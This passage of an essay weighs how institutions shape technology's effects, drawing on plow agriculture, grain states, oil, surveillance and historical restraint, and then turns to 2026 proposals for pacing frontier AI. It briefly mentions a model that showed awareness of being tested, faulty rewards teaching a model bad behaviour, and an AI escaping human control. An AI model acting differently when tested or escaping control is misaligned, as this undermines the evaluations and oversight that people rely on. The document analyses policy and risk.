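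The larger figure is hard to trust because the two groups of crops produce very different estimates. Land suited to wheat, barley and rye strongly predicts plow use, and alone implies an effect of about 14 points. Land suited to sorghum and millet barely predicts plow use, but is associated with an increase of almost 19 points in women's participation. If the plow were the only link between millet and women's work, those figures would mean that plows raise women's participation by about 160 points, which is impossible because participation cannot exceed 100 percent. Millet land must be connected with women's work in some other way, so it fails the exclusion restriction. Alesina and colleagues say that nobody can take the validity of their instruments for granted.

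Comparisons of people under the same government are more convincing. In census data from eight countries, women from plow-using ethnic groups were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force than other women. The difference was also about 4 points among daughters of immigrants to the United States. These daughters grew up under American laws, so the difference probably reflects beliefs their families brought with them. Both figures should be smaller than 12.4 because they leave out the effect of any national laws that plow farming encouraged.

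Past use of the plow probably still has a modest effect on beliefs about women's work. Such beliefs are institutions by Douglass North's broad definition, though they are very different from the rules that decide who governs. They also change. Nearly all of Europe farmed with plows, yet Europe and countries such as the United States are now above average in gender equality. In a blog post about the study, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn warn against concluding that only history matters.

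### Grain, water and rulers

*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that states grew up among people who farmed grain because grain is easier to tax than crops like cassava. A tax collector can seize a barn full of wheat and cart it to the capital. Cassava is harder to take because farmers can leave the root in the ground until they need it, and it rots soon after harvest.

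The usual theory of how states arose is that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus fed rulers and soldiers. Mayshar and colleagues object that extra food would normally have led to a larger population instead of a lasting surplus. They think rulers created the surplus by taking grain. With less food left, the farming population would shrink until each remaining farmer had enough land to feed a family and pay the tax.

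To test this, they used ethnographers' records of more than 1,200 societies, ranked on a five-level scale from no authority above the village to a large state. Rulers might have made people grow grain, which would reverse cause and effect. Mayshar and colleagues therefore used an instrument, which was how many more calories a field of grain can produce than a field of roots in the local climate. They estimate that relying on cereals moves a society up by slightly more than one level, for example from a large chiefdom to a state. The productivity of the land made no detectable difference once they accounted for the choice of crop.

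Mayshar and colleagues' most useful test follows the same places over time. After 1492, ships carried crops between the Americas and the rest of the world, which changed what farmers could grow almost everywhere. Across the territories of 159 modern countries, governments tended to become more complex where grain gained an advantage over roots, but not where the land only became more productive. Because the test compares each place with its own past, permanent features such as mountains cannot explain the result. European conquest was also changing governments in those centuries, but the researchers report that colonization does not account for the result.

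They also say that none of their tests is conclusive or establishes why cereals had this effect. Villages may have needed leaders to manage shared granaries, or grain may have encouraged trade that needed protection. The direct evidence on taxes comes from only 56 societies. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls productive root crops "a curse of plenty" because they prevented states from forming, though some of the people who avoided taxes as a result may not have considered this a curse.

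Irrigation may have influenced what kind of government countries developed. The owner of a canal can cut off water to a farmer who causes trouble, which is impossible with rain. In *Irrigation and Autocracy*, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) calculated the share of each country's farmland on which irrigation could more than double the harvest. The share is zero in Denmark and 100 percent in Egypt. They found that countries that depended on irrigation are about six points less democratic today on a 21-point scale.

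In an earlier version of the study, the gap was almost ten points before adjusting for differences between continents, so much of the raw gap may have other causes. The study measures the potential for irrigation rather than actual canals, because a strong ruler might build more canals. But this measure is only loosely related to where people actually irrigated, and it is highest in very dry countries. Qatar and Turkmenistan both score 100 percent, and both have a great deal of oil or gas. The effect survives controls for natural resources and rainfall, though dry countries may differ in ways that nobody has measured.

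*Where Does Democracy Thrive* (Haber, 2012) finds that stable democracies cluster in places with 540 to 1,200 millimeters of rain a year, while the most persistent autocracies are in deserts and rain forests. Irrigation cannot explain the autocracies in rain forests, so autocracy must have at least one other cause.

The studies of grain and irrigation suggest that rulers gain power when wealth is easy to find, measure and seize. Large data centers have all of these features, since they stay in one place and their electricity use is easy to see. An AI model that people can run on their own computers is more like cassava, which is harder to seize than grain. If most of the value of AI comes from large data centers, governments and the data centers' owners may find that value unusually easy to control.

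This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies average across many societies and cover effects that developed over centuries. They cannot show how quickly a new technology changes a government that already has courts and elections.

### The cotton gin

Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794. It pulled the seeds out of short-staple cotton, the only kind that grew well across most of the American South. A worker could clean about a pound a day by hand and about 50 pounds with a small gin. Planters could now sell as much cotton as they could grow, and they used enslaved people to grow it.

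The American cotton crop rose from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860. The enslaved population rose from about 700,000 to about 4 million, but the gin did not cause all of that increase, since most of it came from births and the population was already growing before Whitney patented the gin. The gin most clearly made slavery more profitable and helped it spread. Slaveholders and traders moved roughly a million enslaved people to new cotton land farther south and west, and slaveholders had more wealth to defend in Congress and eventually in war.

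The cotton gin did not require slavery. The cotton it cleaned supplied mills in New England and Lancashire that paid wages. After the Civil War ended slavery in 1865, many freed people grew cotton as tenants or sharecroppers, and by about 1880 the American crop had passed its prewar record. These farmers could no longer be bought and sold, but debt and violence kept many of them poor.

The cotton gin is a single case, and nobody knows what it would have done in a South without slavery in the 1790s. But the years after 1865 are a fairly good comparison, because the South had the same land and the same machine under a different law. The comparison suggests that the gin strengthened slavery because slavery was already there. Someone who studied only the South before the war might have concluded instead that cotton gins cause slavery.

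### Why rulers might stop needing people

Some people think advanced AI would undermine democracy even in countries with good institutions. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies will lose their reasons to care about ordinary people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), makes a closely related argument. The reasoning they share is roughly this:

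1. Rulers and employers have shared power and wealth partly because they needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight.
2. Advanced AI will be able to do most of this work at a lower cost.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to use AI instead of people.
4. Once they no longer need people, they will have much less reason to share.
5. Existing laws and elections will not be enough to make them.
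6. So most people will lose power, even if the economy grows.

Drago and Laine concentrate on the incentives of powerful people. Kulveit and colleagues think that powerful people could lose control too, even if nobody plans a coup and no AI system seeks power. In their view, economies, cultures and governments have served human needs partly because they could not work without human participation. As AI takes over more of that participation, each can drift away from what people want. The changes also reinforce each other. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI can pay for lobbying and media that weaken the laws restraining them.

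The first premise has plenty of historical support but is incomplete. American planters needed labor, and they obtained it by force. Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what the ruler needs by leaving, striking or fighting. *Landowners and Democracy* describes a case in Prussia where the need for labor did help workers. Landowners who were short of workers were more likely to support the secret ballot, because they had more to lose by intimidating their workers at elections. But the paper also lists powerful landowners in Britain, Colombia, Pakistan and elsewhere who eventually supported democracy, so elites sometimes share power for other reasons.

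Advanced AI could remove the motive for forced labor as well as the power of free workers. A planter with good enough machines would have no use for slaves. That would be a gain, but it would not give him a reason to support people whose labor he no longer needed.

Modern governments rely heavily on workers for taxes. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. If wages collapsed, the government would have to tax AI companies and their owners instead. A few hundred firms that supplied most of its revenue could demand a great deal in return.

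To support the second and third premises, Drago and Laine describe a company that can buy an AI system for $10,000 a year that does a junior employee's work better and for at least 80 percent less. The company first stops hiring junior staff, then dismisses those it has, and then replaces more senior staff as the systems improve. Competitors that refuse to do this lose business. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions, high costs and skeptical managers could slow this down. The premise about ability has become easier to believe since they wrote in April 2025, because AI agents can now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Soldiers, nurses and builders will probably be harder to replace than programmers, so governments may still need many people for some time after offices no longer do.

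### Oil states and their exceptions

Drago and Laine base the fourth premise on an analogy with the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with valuable natural resources to be worse governed than countries without them. A government funded by oil doesn't need a productive population to tax, so it has less reason to build schools or listen to voters. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross reports that oil states are about 50 percent more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers.

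But comparing countries with one another cannot show that oil made them autocratic. Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over as much as two centuries and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as they came to rely more on resources. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and started to collect most of the profit themselves. If they are right, having oil was not enough to make a country less democratic. The effect also depended on who received the profit, which was a decision about ownership.

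Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It had been a democracy for generations before companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. Its government taxes the profits heavily and saves much of the money in a public fund that invests abroad. Botswana was very poor when geologists found diamonds there in 1967, soon after independence, and it has held regular elections ever since. So a country doesn't need to be rich already to avoid the curse. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) found more generally that resources slow growth in countries with bad institutions but not in those with good ones.

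Norway's experience with oil supports the view that strong institutions can control a sudden source of wealth. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, because the Norwegian state still depends on its people, most of whom work outside the oil industry and pay taxes on their earnings. Even the least democratic oil states need soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd. AI that could replace them could remove this need, which oil has not done.

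AI could also be less of a curse than oil. A ruler who controls an oil field can sell the oil at the world price and keep the difference between that price and the low cost of pumping it. If many companies offer similar AI systems, competition will push prices down toward costs, and much of the gain will go to customers. The analogy with oil therefore holds only if a few companies or governments control the best systems or the computers that run them.

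### Facial recognition in China

The most direct evidence about AI and political power comes from facial recognition, a much simpler technology than the one Drago and Laine fear. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared records of protest across China with local governments' purchases of facial recognition, and found that governments bought more of it after unrest in their area.

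It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the places that buy the most may be those that expect the most trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which officials can't control. Weather that encourages protest led to fewer protests in places that had previously bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less. The companies that won the contracts also went on to produce more software, including products for private customers, so suppressing protest seems to have helped the industry grow.

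These results are fairly persuasive, with one important weakness. The protest records come from news reports, so a local government that became better at silencing journalists could appear to have fewer protests. Facial recognition makes a revolt harder to organize, which weakens a different source of ordinary people's power than replacing workers or soldiers would.

An earlier study by Xu (2021) comes closer to the fourth premise. Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they received digital surveillance systems. Arrests of activists and spending on public security rose, while the provision of public goods fell. Xu argues that a ruler who cannot identify his opponents has to keep everyone reasonably content, but surveillance lets him identify and arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

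In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and colleagues later found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import this technology from China, especially in years when they had unrest. Their imports of American AI did not follow this pattern. Their purchases from China coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions. Surveillance may weaken institutions, or governments that are already becoming more repressive may buy cameras. Either way, existing institutions seem to influence who wants the technology, much as slavery influenced what planters did with the cotton gin.

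### What might keep ordinary people powerful

One reason for hope is that democracy might outlast the economy that made voters valuable, because institutions can persist after the conditions that supported them are gone. Keller points out in *Water Above the Ocean* that Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult, long after the age of powerful monarchs.

But Thai kings have had generals and wealthy families on their side. If advanced AI takes away ordinary people's economic power, democracy will lose many of its strongest defenders, and its laws will depend more on habit, on officials' sense of duty and on whoever controls the AI. Easy money tempted Norway's politicians to weaken its institutions, but the defenders of those institutions were as strong after the discovery of oil as before it. The tendency of institutions to persist is therefore a better reason to expect democracy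 to survive the first years of advanced AI than to survive indefinitely.

Voters might use those years well. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions, largely because retirees vote. This is good evidence that people don't have to be productive to receive a share of what others produce. But pensioners have advantages that a whole population without work would lack. Their children work, and most workers expect to retire.

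People could also keep some economic power by owning capital. Suppose AI makes shares worth ten times as much. A household with $50,000 in a pension fund would then have $500,000, and a 4 percent return would give it $20,000 a year. A household with no savings would still have nothing, so private ownership would protect people very unevenly unless governments spread it more widely, for example through a public fund like Norway's. But ownership, like the vote, is a legal right, worth little if nobody can make the government respect it. Keller thinks it is a bad bet to rely on the kindness of rulers or on the power of people who do no economically valuable work.

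AI might make it easier for people to defend their rights. A local newspaper could use it to read every contract a city signs, and an opposition party with a small staff could check a national budget line by line. Until now, work on that scale has required large organizations, which are easier for governments to watch or buy off. But these uses require access to records, which the governments that most need checking are the least likely to provide. A security ministry could also use the same systems to read everyone's messages.

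Drago and Laine do not think the loss of power is inevitable, and they propose three responses. The first is better defenses against AI catastrophes, partly so that fear of disaster does not become a reason to centralize control. The second is for developers to build AI that makes individuals more capable and answers to the person using it. The third is institutions that are more responsive to ordinary people. Personal AI would help people bargain only while a person using AI could still do something valuable that AI could not do alone. Stronger institutions could keep helping after that, but people would have to build them while governments and companies still needed their work.

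## Whether institutions can hold back or redirect a powerful technology

If people need to strengthen their institutions before advanced AI can do most of their work, it matters whether anyone can give them more time. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay or regulate a powerful technology, but think nobody can forgo one that offers quick, overwhelming advantages.

Governments that restrain a technology may be trying to stop it, delay it, or redirect it. Stopping it means that nobody uses it, or at least that some countries able to use it never do. Delaying it means people get it later than they otherwise would. Redirecting it means people develop a different technology, or a different version of the same one, to do much the same job. An attempt to stop a technology can fail and still delay it for decades.

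### Nuclear weapons

Nothing else gives a country as much destructive power as nuclear weapons, so they are a hard test of restraint. Barnett and colleagues count them as a failure of restraint because many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them.

The attempt to stop nuclear weapons altogether failed. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the authority was running. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb in 1949. By 1964 Britain, France and China had tested bombs too.

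Limiting the number of nuclear states went much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there could be 15 or 20 of them by 1975. In 2025 there were nine. Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan and South Korea all explored building nuclear weapons and then dropped the idea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Several things made it possible to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large, expensive and hard to hide. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty gave inspectors access to civilian plants. The United States also offered some allies protection and threatened to withdraw it if they built a bomb. The system had serious gaps. Inspectors did not discover a secret Iraqi program until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea joined the treaty but later left it.

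Many countries have forgone the overwhelming military advantage of nuclear weapons for half a century and stayed independent. But most of those with the strongest reasons to want these weapons had a nuclear-armed ally, which was a partial substitute for having their own. And limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries still leaves the world with about 12,000 warheads.

### Nuclear power and human cloning

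The United States nearly stopped building nuclear reactors. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new ones for about 30 years, and they canceled more than 100 that they had already ordered. Barnett and colleagues exaggerate when they write that the country nearly ended nuclear power, since its reactors still produce almost a fifth of its electricity, and more in total than any other country's reactors.

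France, by contrast, announced a huge program of reactor building in 1974, after the price of oil had soared, and by 1990 reactors produced about three-quarters of its electricity. France had little coal or gas, and its single state-owned utility could build many reactors to similar designs. The United States had cheap coal and dozens of utilities, and its safety rules often changed while a reactor was under construction. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also discouraged orders, which had mostly stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

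The two countries knew the same physics, but their institutions helped produce very different results. Neither lost its independence or its wealth. Barnett and colleagues are probably right that this was possible because other fuels could be used instead, though using them did harm, including to Americans who breathed the smoke from coal plants.

Human cloning is weaker evidence that institutions can hold back a technology than it seems. Many governments banned the cloning of people soon after Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, although the United States never passed a federal ban. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, but there is no good evidence that anyone has cloned a person. However, few people have much reason to try, because the procedure is dangerous, infertile couples have other options, and a government that wanted cloned soldiers would have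 to wait 20 years for them to grow up.

A norm may not stop a scientist who has a motive to break it. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, although scientists around the world had agreed that nobody should do this yet. A court sent him to prison for three years.

### Biological weapons and a secret program

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. The weapons were unpredictable, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little need for them. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors.

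The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its program. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. The whole program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

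The treaty therefore failed to stop one of the two countries that mattered most. But the Americans did not restart their program, and the Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage from nearly 20 years of cheating. An unverified promise is much safer when breaking it brings little reward. If the weapons had been as useful as a better tank or missile, the American decision could have been disastrous.

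### Machines and codes that crossed borders

In the eighteenth century, Britain tried to keep its industrial methods to itself. Parliament passed a law in 1718 to stop skilled workers from taking their trades abroad, and from 1774 it also restricted exports of textile machinery. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to the United States. Within about a year, he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island.

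Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating and textile machinery from being exported, but Americans had Richard Arkwright's spinning machine running by 1790, 21 years after he patented it in England. The ban does not explain all of the delay, since the Americans also lacked mechanics and capital and were at war for part of that time. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and removed the last limits on machinery exports in 1843. The restrictions probably slowed Britain's rivals, but they did not keep them out of the industry.

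American controls on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, were even harder to enforce. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials listen to encrypted calls, but few people wanted it.

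The US export controls failed to stop strong encryption, but they did weaken some products. Until the government dropped most of the controls in 2000, American companies sold foreigners web browsers with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. The domestic versions had 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption and that attackers could exploit it, so the policy was still making web users a little less safe 15 years later.

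### Solar power

Drago offers renewable energy as an example of how to steer a technology. Governments and investors supported it before it could compete, and it is now often the cheapest source of new electricity. He exaggerates when he puts its share of the world's electricity at close to half, since it was about a third in 2024, and much of that came from dams. But the price of solar panels has fallen from about $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s, in today's money, to well under $1.

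The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 percent with each doubling of total production, so ten doublings cut it to about 11 percent of what it was. Each sale therefore made later panels slightly cheaper, but no buyer had much reason to pay extra for the benefit of future buyers. Japan subsidized rooftop panels in the 1990s, and a German law of 2000 guaranteed panel owners a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Chinese factories later produced panels on an enormous scale.

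Germany did not need a treaty or a way to check whether other countries were cheating, because other countries wanted solar panels once they were cheap. This is a big advantage of redirection over restraint, but redirection works only if the alternative can become good enough. It also doesn't remove the original technology, and the world still burns about as much coal as ever.

### A tendency rather than a rule

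The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| | Advantage to users | Substitutes | Ease of checking | Who had to cooperate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Partial, from allies | Moderate | Dozens of states | Not stopped, but limited to nine states |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Good | Easy | One country at a time | US construction almost stopped for decades |
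| Human cloning | Small and slow | Good | Hard | Any capable laboratory | No known births |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful for nuclear powers | Good for nuclear powers | Very hard | Dozens of states | US stopped, Soviet Union cheated |
| Textile machinery | Large | Poor | Hard | Every skilled emigrant | Some delay |
| Strong encryption | Large | Poor | Very hard | Every programmer | Weaker products abroad for some years |
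| Solar power | Small at first | Good | Unnecessary | A few governments willing to pay | Redirected investment |

Restraint lasted longest where the technology offered little advantage or a substitute existed. It failed for spinning machines and encryption, which were very useful and could be carried across a border in someone's head or on a disk. This evidence broadly supports Barnett and colleagues, but nuclear weapons are an exception. They offered the greatest advantage of all, yet most countries that could have built them never did, apparently because the plants needed to make them were hard to hide and powerful governments worked to stop their spread.

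Individual countries can therefore sometimes restrain a technology that has large and irreplaceable advantages. Humanity as a whole may be unable to, since in none of these cases did every country permanently give up such a technology. But seven cases are far too few to measure the importance of four factors, especially when the factors tend to occur together.

The choice of cases can also bias estimates of how often restraint works. Suppose governments tried to restrain 20 technologies with overwhelming advantages and succeeded with ten. If nobody ever learned how useful six of the restrained technologies would have been, a historian would count ten failures and four successes, and conclude that restraint fails 71 percent of the time instead of half. Drago describes a version of this bias, complaining that people judge a technology's importance by whether it arrived. Governments can also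 bias the count the other way by taking credit for stopping technologies that would have failed anyway.

### AI on the same measures

Advanced AI probably gives those who use it a very large advantage. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company or country that stopped using AI for research would give up that speed as well as the products.

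There is no good substitute for AI in general, but a slowdown doesn't require anyone to give it up. If a government delays the next model by three months, everyone can still use the current one as a substitute, whereas a ban on nuclear weapons requires an army to go without them. A short delay is therefore much easier to accept than a ban, though it becomes harder to accept as the gap between the delayed model and its predecessor grows, or if a rival doesn't wait.

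The small number of companies at the frontier also makes coordination somewhat easier. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September. Four companies are much easier to bring together than every programmer in the world. But the number is small partly because training a leading model has required so many expensive chips, and that could change.

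### Rules based on training compute

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. They are scarce, fill large buildings, and use a lot of electricity. Many rules therefore depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the frontier models they cover.

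In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a strong reason to doubt training-compute thresholds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more to the growth in capabilities than extra compute has. He expects a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

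Anthropic has asked since June for a lower threshold of 10²⁵. That would cover more models, but not for long if algorithms keep improving quickly. Suppose they become three times as efficient each year. The compute needed for a given capability after t years is then

10²⁶ / 3ᵗ

The training compute needed to reach the same capabilities falls to 10²⁵ operations after about 2.1 years. Lawmakers would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every two years to keep covering those capabilities, and each cut would bring in more small developers.

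*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this is also a problem for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. If a dangerous model needs less compute, a secret project can be smaller. Vladimir Nesov cautions in a reply that the claim covers only "most" of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the effect on treaties depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require.

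Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, though, because companies use enormous amounts of it to run experiments and generate training data. A final training run can use little compute even if finding the recipe took a hundred times as much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run 4 times as efficient. If that pattern is typical, a secret project with few chips would gain less from frontier developers' discoveries than those developers did.

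So Kaplan's figures weaken the case for rules about single training runs more than the case for rules about a company's or country's total supply of chips. The big exception is when a company's efficient recipe is stolen or published, because others can then use it without paying for the experiments, much as Slater used Arkwright's design.

### What else regulators could measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that AI companies adopt shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

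Kaplan objects that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model to complete tasks. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, 0.876 compared with 0.902. But o3 was more capable, scoring 149 on Anthropic's combined index of tests, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. A limit set between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

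A company could also make its loss look worse without losing much business, since customers don't pay for low loss. And a limit on pretraining might unintentionally redirect companies toward more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks can be riskier because a mistake in the rewards teaches a model to behave badly. In preliminary evidence from Anthropic, larger pretrained models behaved slightly better in its alignment tests after similar later training, but the largest model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which makes the comparison hard to trust.

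Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and how much AI contributes to AI research, and have outside evaluators check them from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that current practice is still far from this. METR had a lot of access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to rely on METR's account of it. Nuclear inspectors face similar demands for secrecy, but they can measure uranium, while AI evaluators must often judge ambiguous evidence about research.

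*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log how they use all of their chips. In its example, research to improve capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, and serving customers takes 51 percent. Dean and Larsen admit that basic logs would be too easy to falsify, but think that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. Nobody has tried this system on companies that could gain billions of dollars by cheating.

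### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A determinist would say something similar, but the signatories think governments could change the situation.

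In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, he set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and slow frontier development overall. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

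Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times attributes to pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate.

A rough calculation suggests that he is right for now. Suppose a company's current model doubles its research speed and a new one would raise it to 2.2 times the unassisted speed. Waiting 14 days means doing 28 days' worth of unassisted research instead of 30.8, a difference the new model could make up in 1.3 days. If the new model would instead raise the speed to 4 times, the same wait would set research back 7 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is accelerating research fastest, which is when the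 rule's supporters want it to. It also caps the number of times a year that a new model can help build the next one, at 26 with a 14-day wait and 4 with a 90-day wait.

Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei says the delay freed staff who found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. So at least one leading company has slowed itself down without a law requiring it, though only by weeks.

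OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November. Holding back a release protects the public from that model, but it doesn't necessarily slow research, because a company can keep using its models internally. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, well above the 179.4 scored by its best public model.

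Even modest proposals have met opposition. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He means that companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The criticism is partly fair for audits, because large companies can bear the fixed costs more easily. It is less fair for the waiting period, which holds back the companies at the frontier and gives others time to catch up.

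Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei, whose company he thinks is winning the race, but wants the public rather than the industry to regulate AI. Karpf argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

Competition law could also keep companies from slowing down together. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Whatever the merits of the suit, the law normally treats an agreement among rivals to produce less as harmful to customers. Companies would largely avoid this problem if the government set the pace, so their ability to slow down together may depend on the legislation that Sacks opposes.

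### China and the control of chips

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause first, to show that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a deal with China.

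The United States announced a hotline with China for AI incidents after a summit in September, and in November Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A hotline could help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, five years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and nine years before their first agreement to limit missiles.

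The United States can impose export controls without China's consent. It began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, and has tightened and loosened the limits several times since. Amodei wants to keep the controls and, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supports three bills that would strengthen them.

The chip export controls resemble Britain's ban on exporting machinery, but they should work better for a while. An engineer can't rebuild a modern chip factory from memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, dominates the market for the most advanced machines that print the circuits. Still, people can smuggle chips or rent them in other countries, and China has a strong incentive to develop its own. The British precedent suggests that export controls can delay a rival but probably not stop it. They also don't limit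 how fast American companies develop AI, so they slow AI as a whole only if the leaders use the extra time to slow down.

### Redirecting AI

Drago wants powerful AI systems that keep people useful, which he compares to renewable energy. He thinks talented researchers have unusual influence over whether such systems get built, because so few people can advance the frontier. Meta reportedly offered one of them more than a billion dollars. If such researchers chose to work on tools that help people instead of systems that replace them, spending more money would not quickly produce others with the same ability. But their influence may not last if AI takes over more of the research.

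Subsidies could help tools that keep people useful, as they helped solar power, but these tools face harder competition. Coal was not getting dramatically better while solar panels were getting cheaper, whereas autonomous systems are improving rapidly, and may use many of the same advances as the tools.

Redirection looks more promising for technologies that are useful alongside more capable AI, such as better security software, more reliable monitoring and secure ways to verify what chips are doing. A government could pay for these without a treaty, and other countries would have good reasons to use them.

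## Which outcomes of advanced AI governance could change

People who use history to argue for governing AI usually reason something like this:

1. Institutions have caused large differences between societies that had access to the same technology.
2. Advanced AI will be a technology of this kind, widely available but with effects that depend on a society's institutions.
3. AI governance choices create institutional differences of comparable size.
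4. So those choices have high leverage.

The first premise is true of Korea, where the income gap between North and South is too large for war, aid or sanctions to explain. It is probably true of former colonies too, though nobody knows how large the effect is there. The other two premises are harder to defend. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that people can choose their institutions and choose them well.

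### Harm that crosses borders

Most effects of institutions are local, which is why economists can compare North and South Korea. When a North Korean collective farm has a bad harvest, shops in Seoul still sell rice. But an AI system that escaped human control in one country could harm people everywhere, however good their own institutions were.

Suppose five countries each have one company building advanced AI. Four of the companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, and the fifth has a 10 percent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

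1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.90) = 13.5 percent

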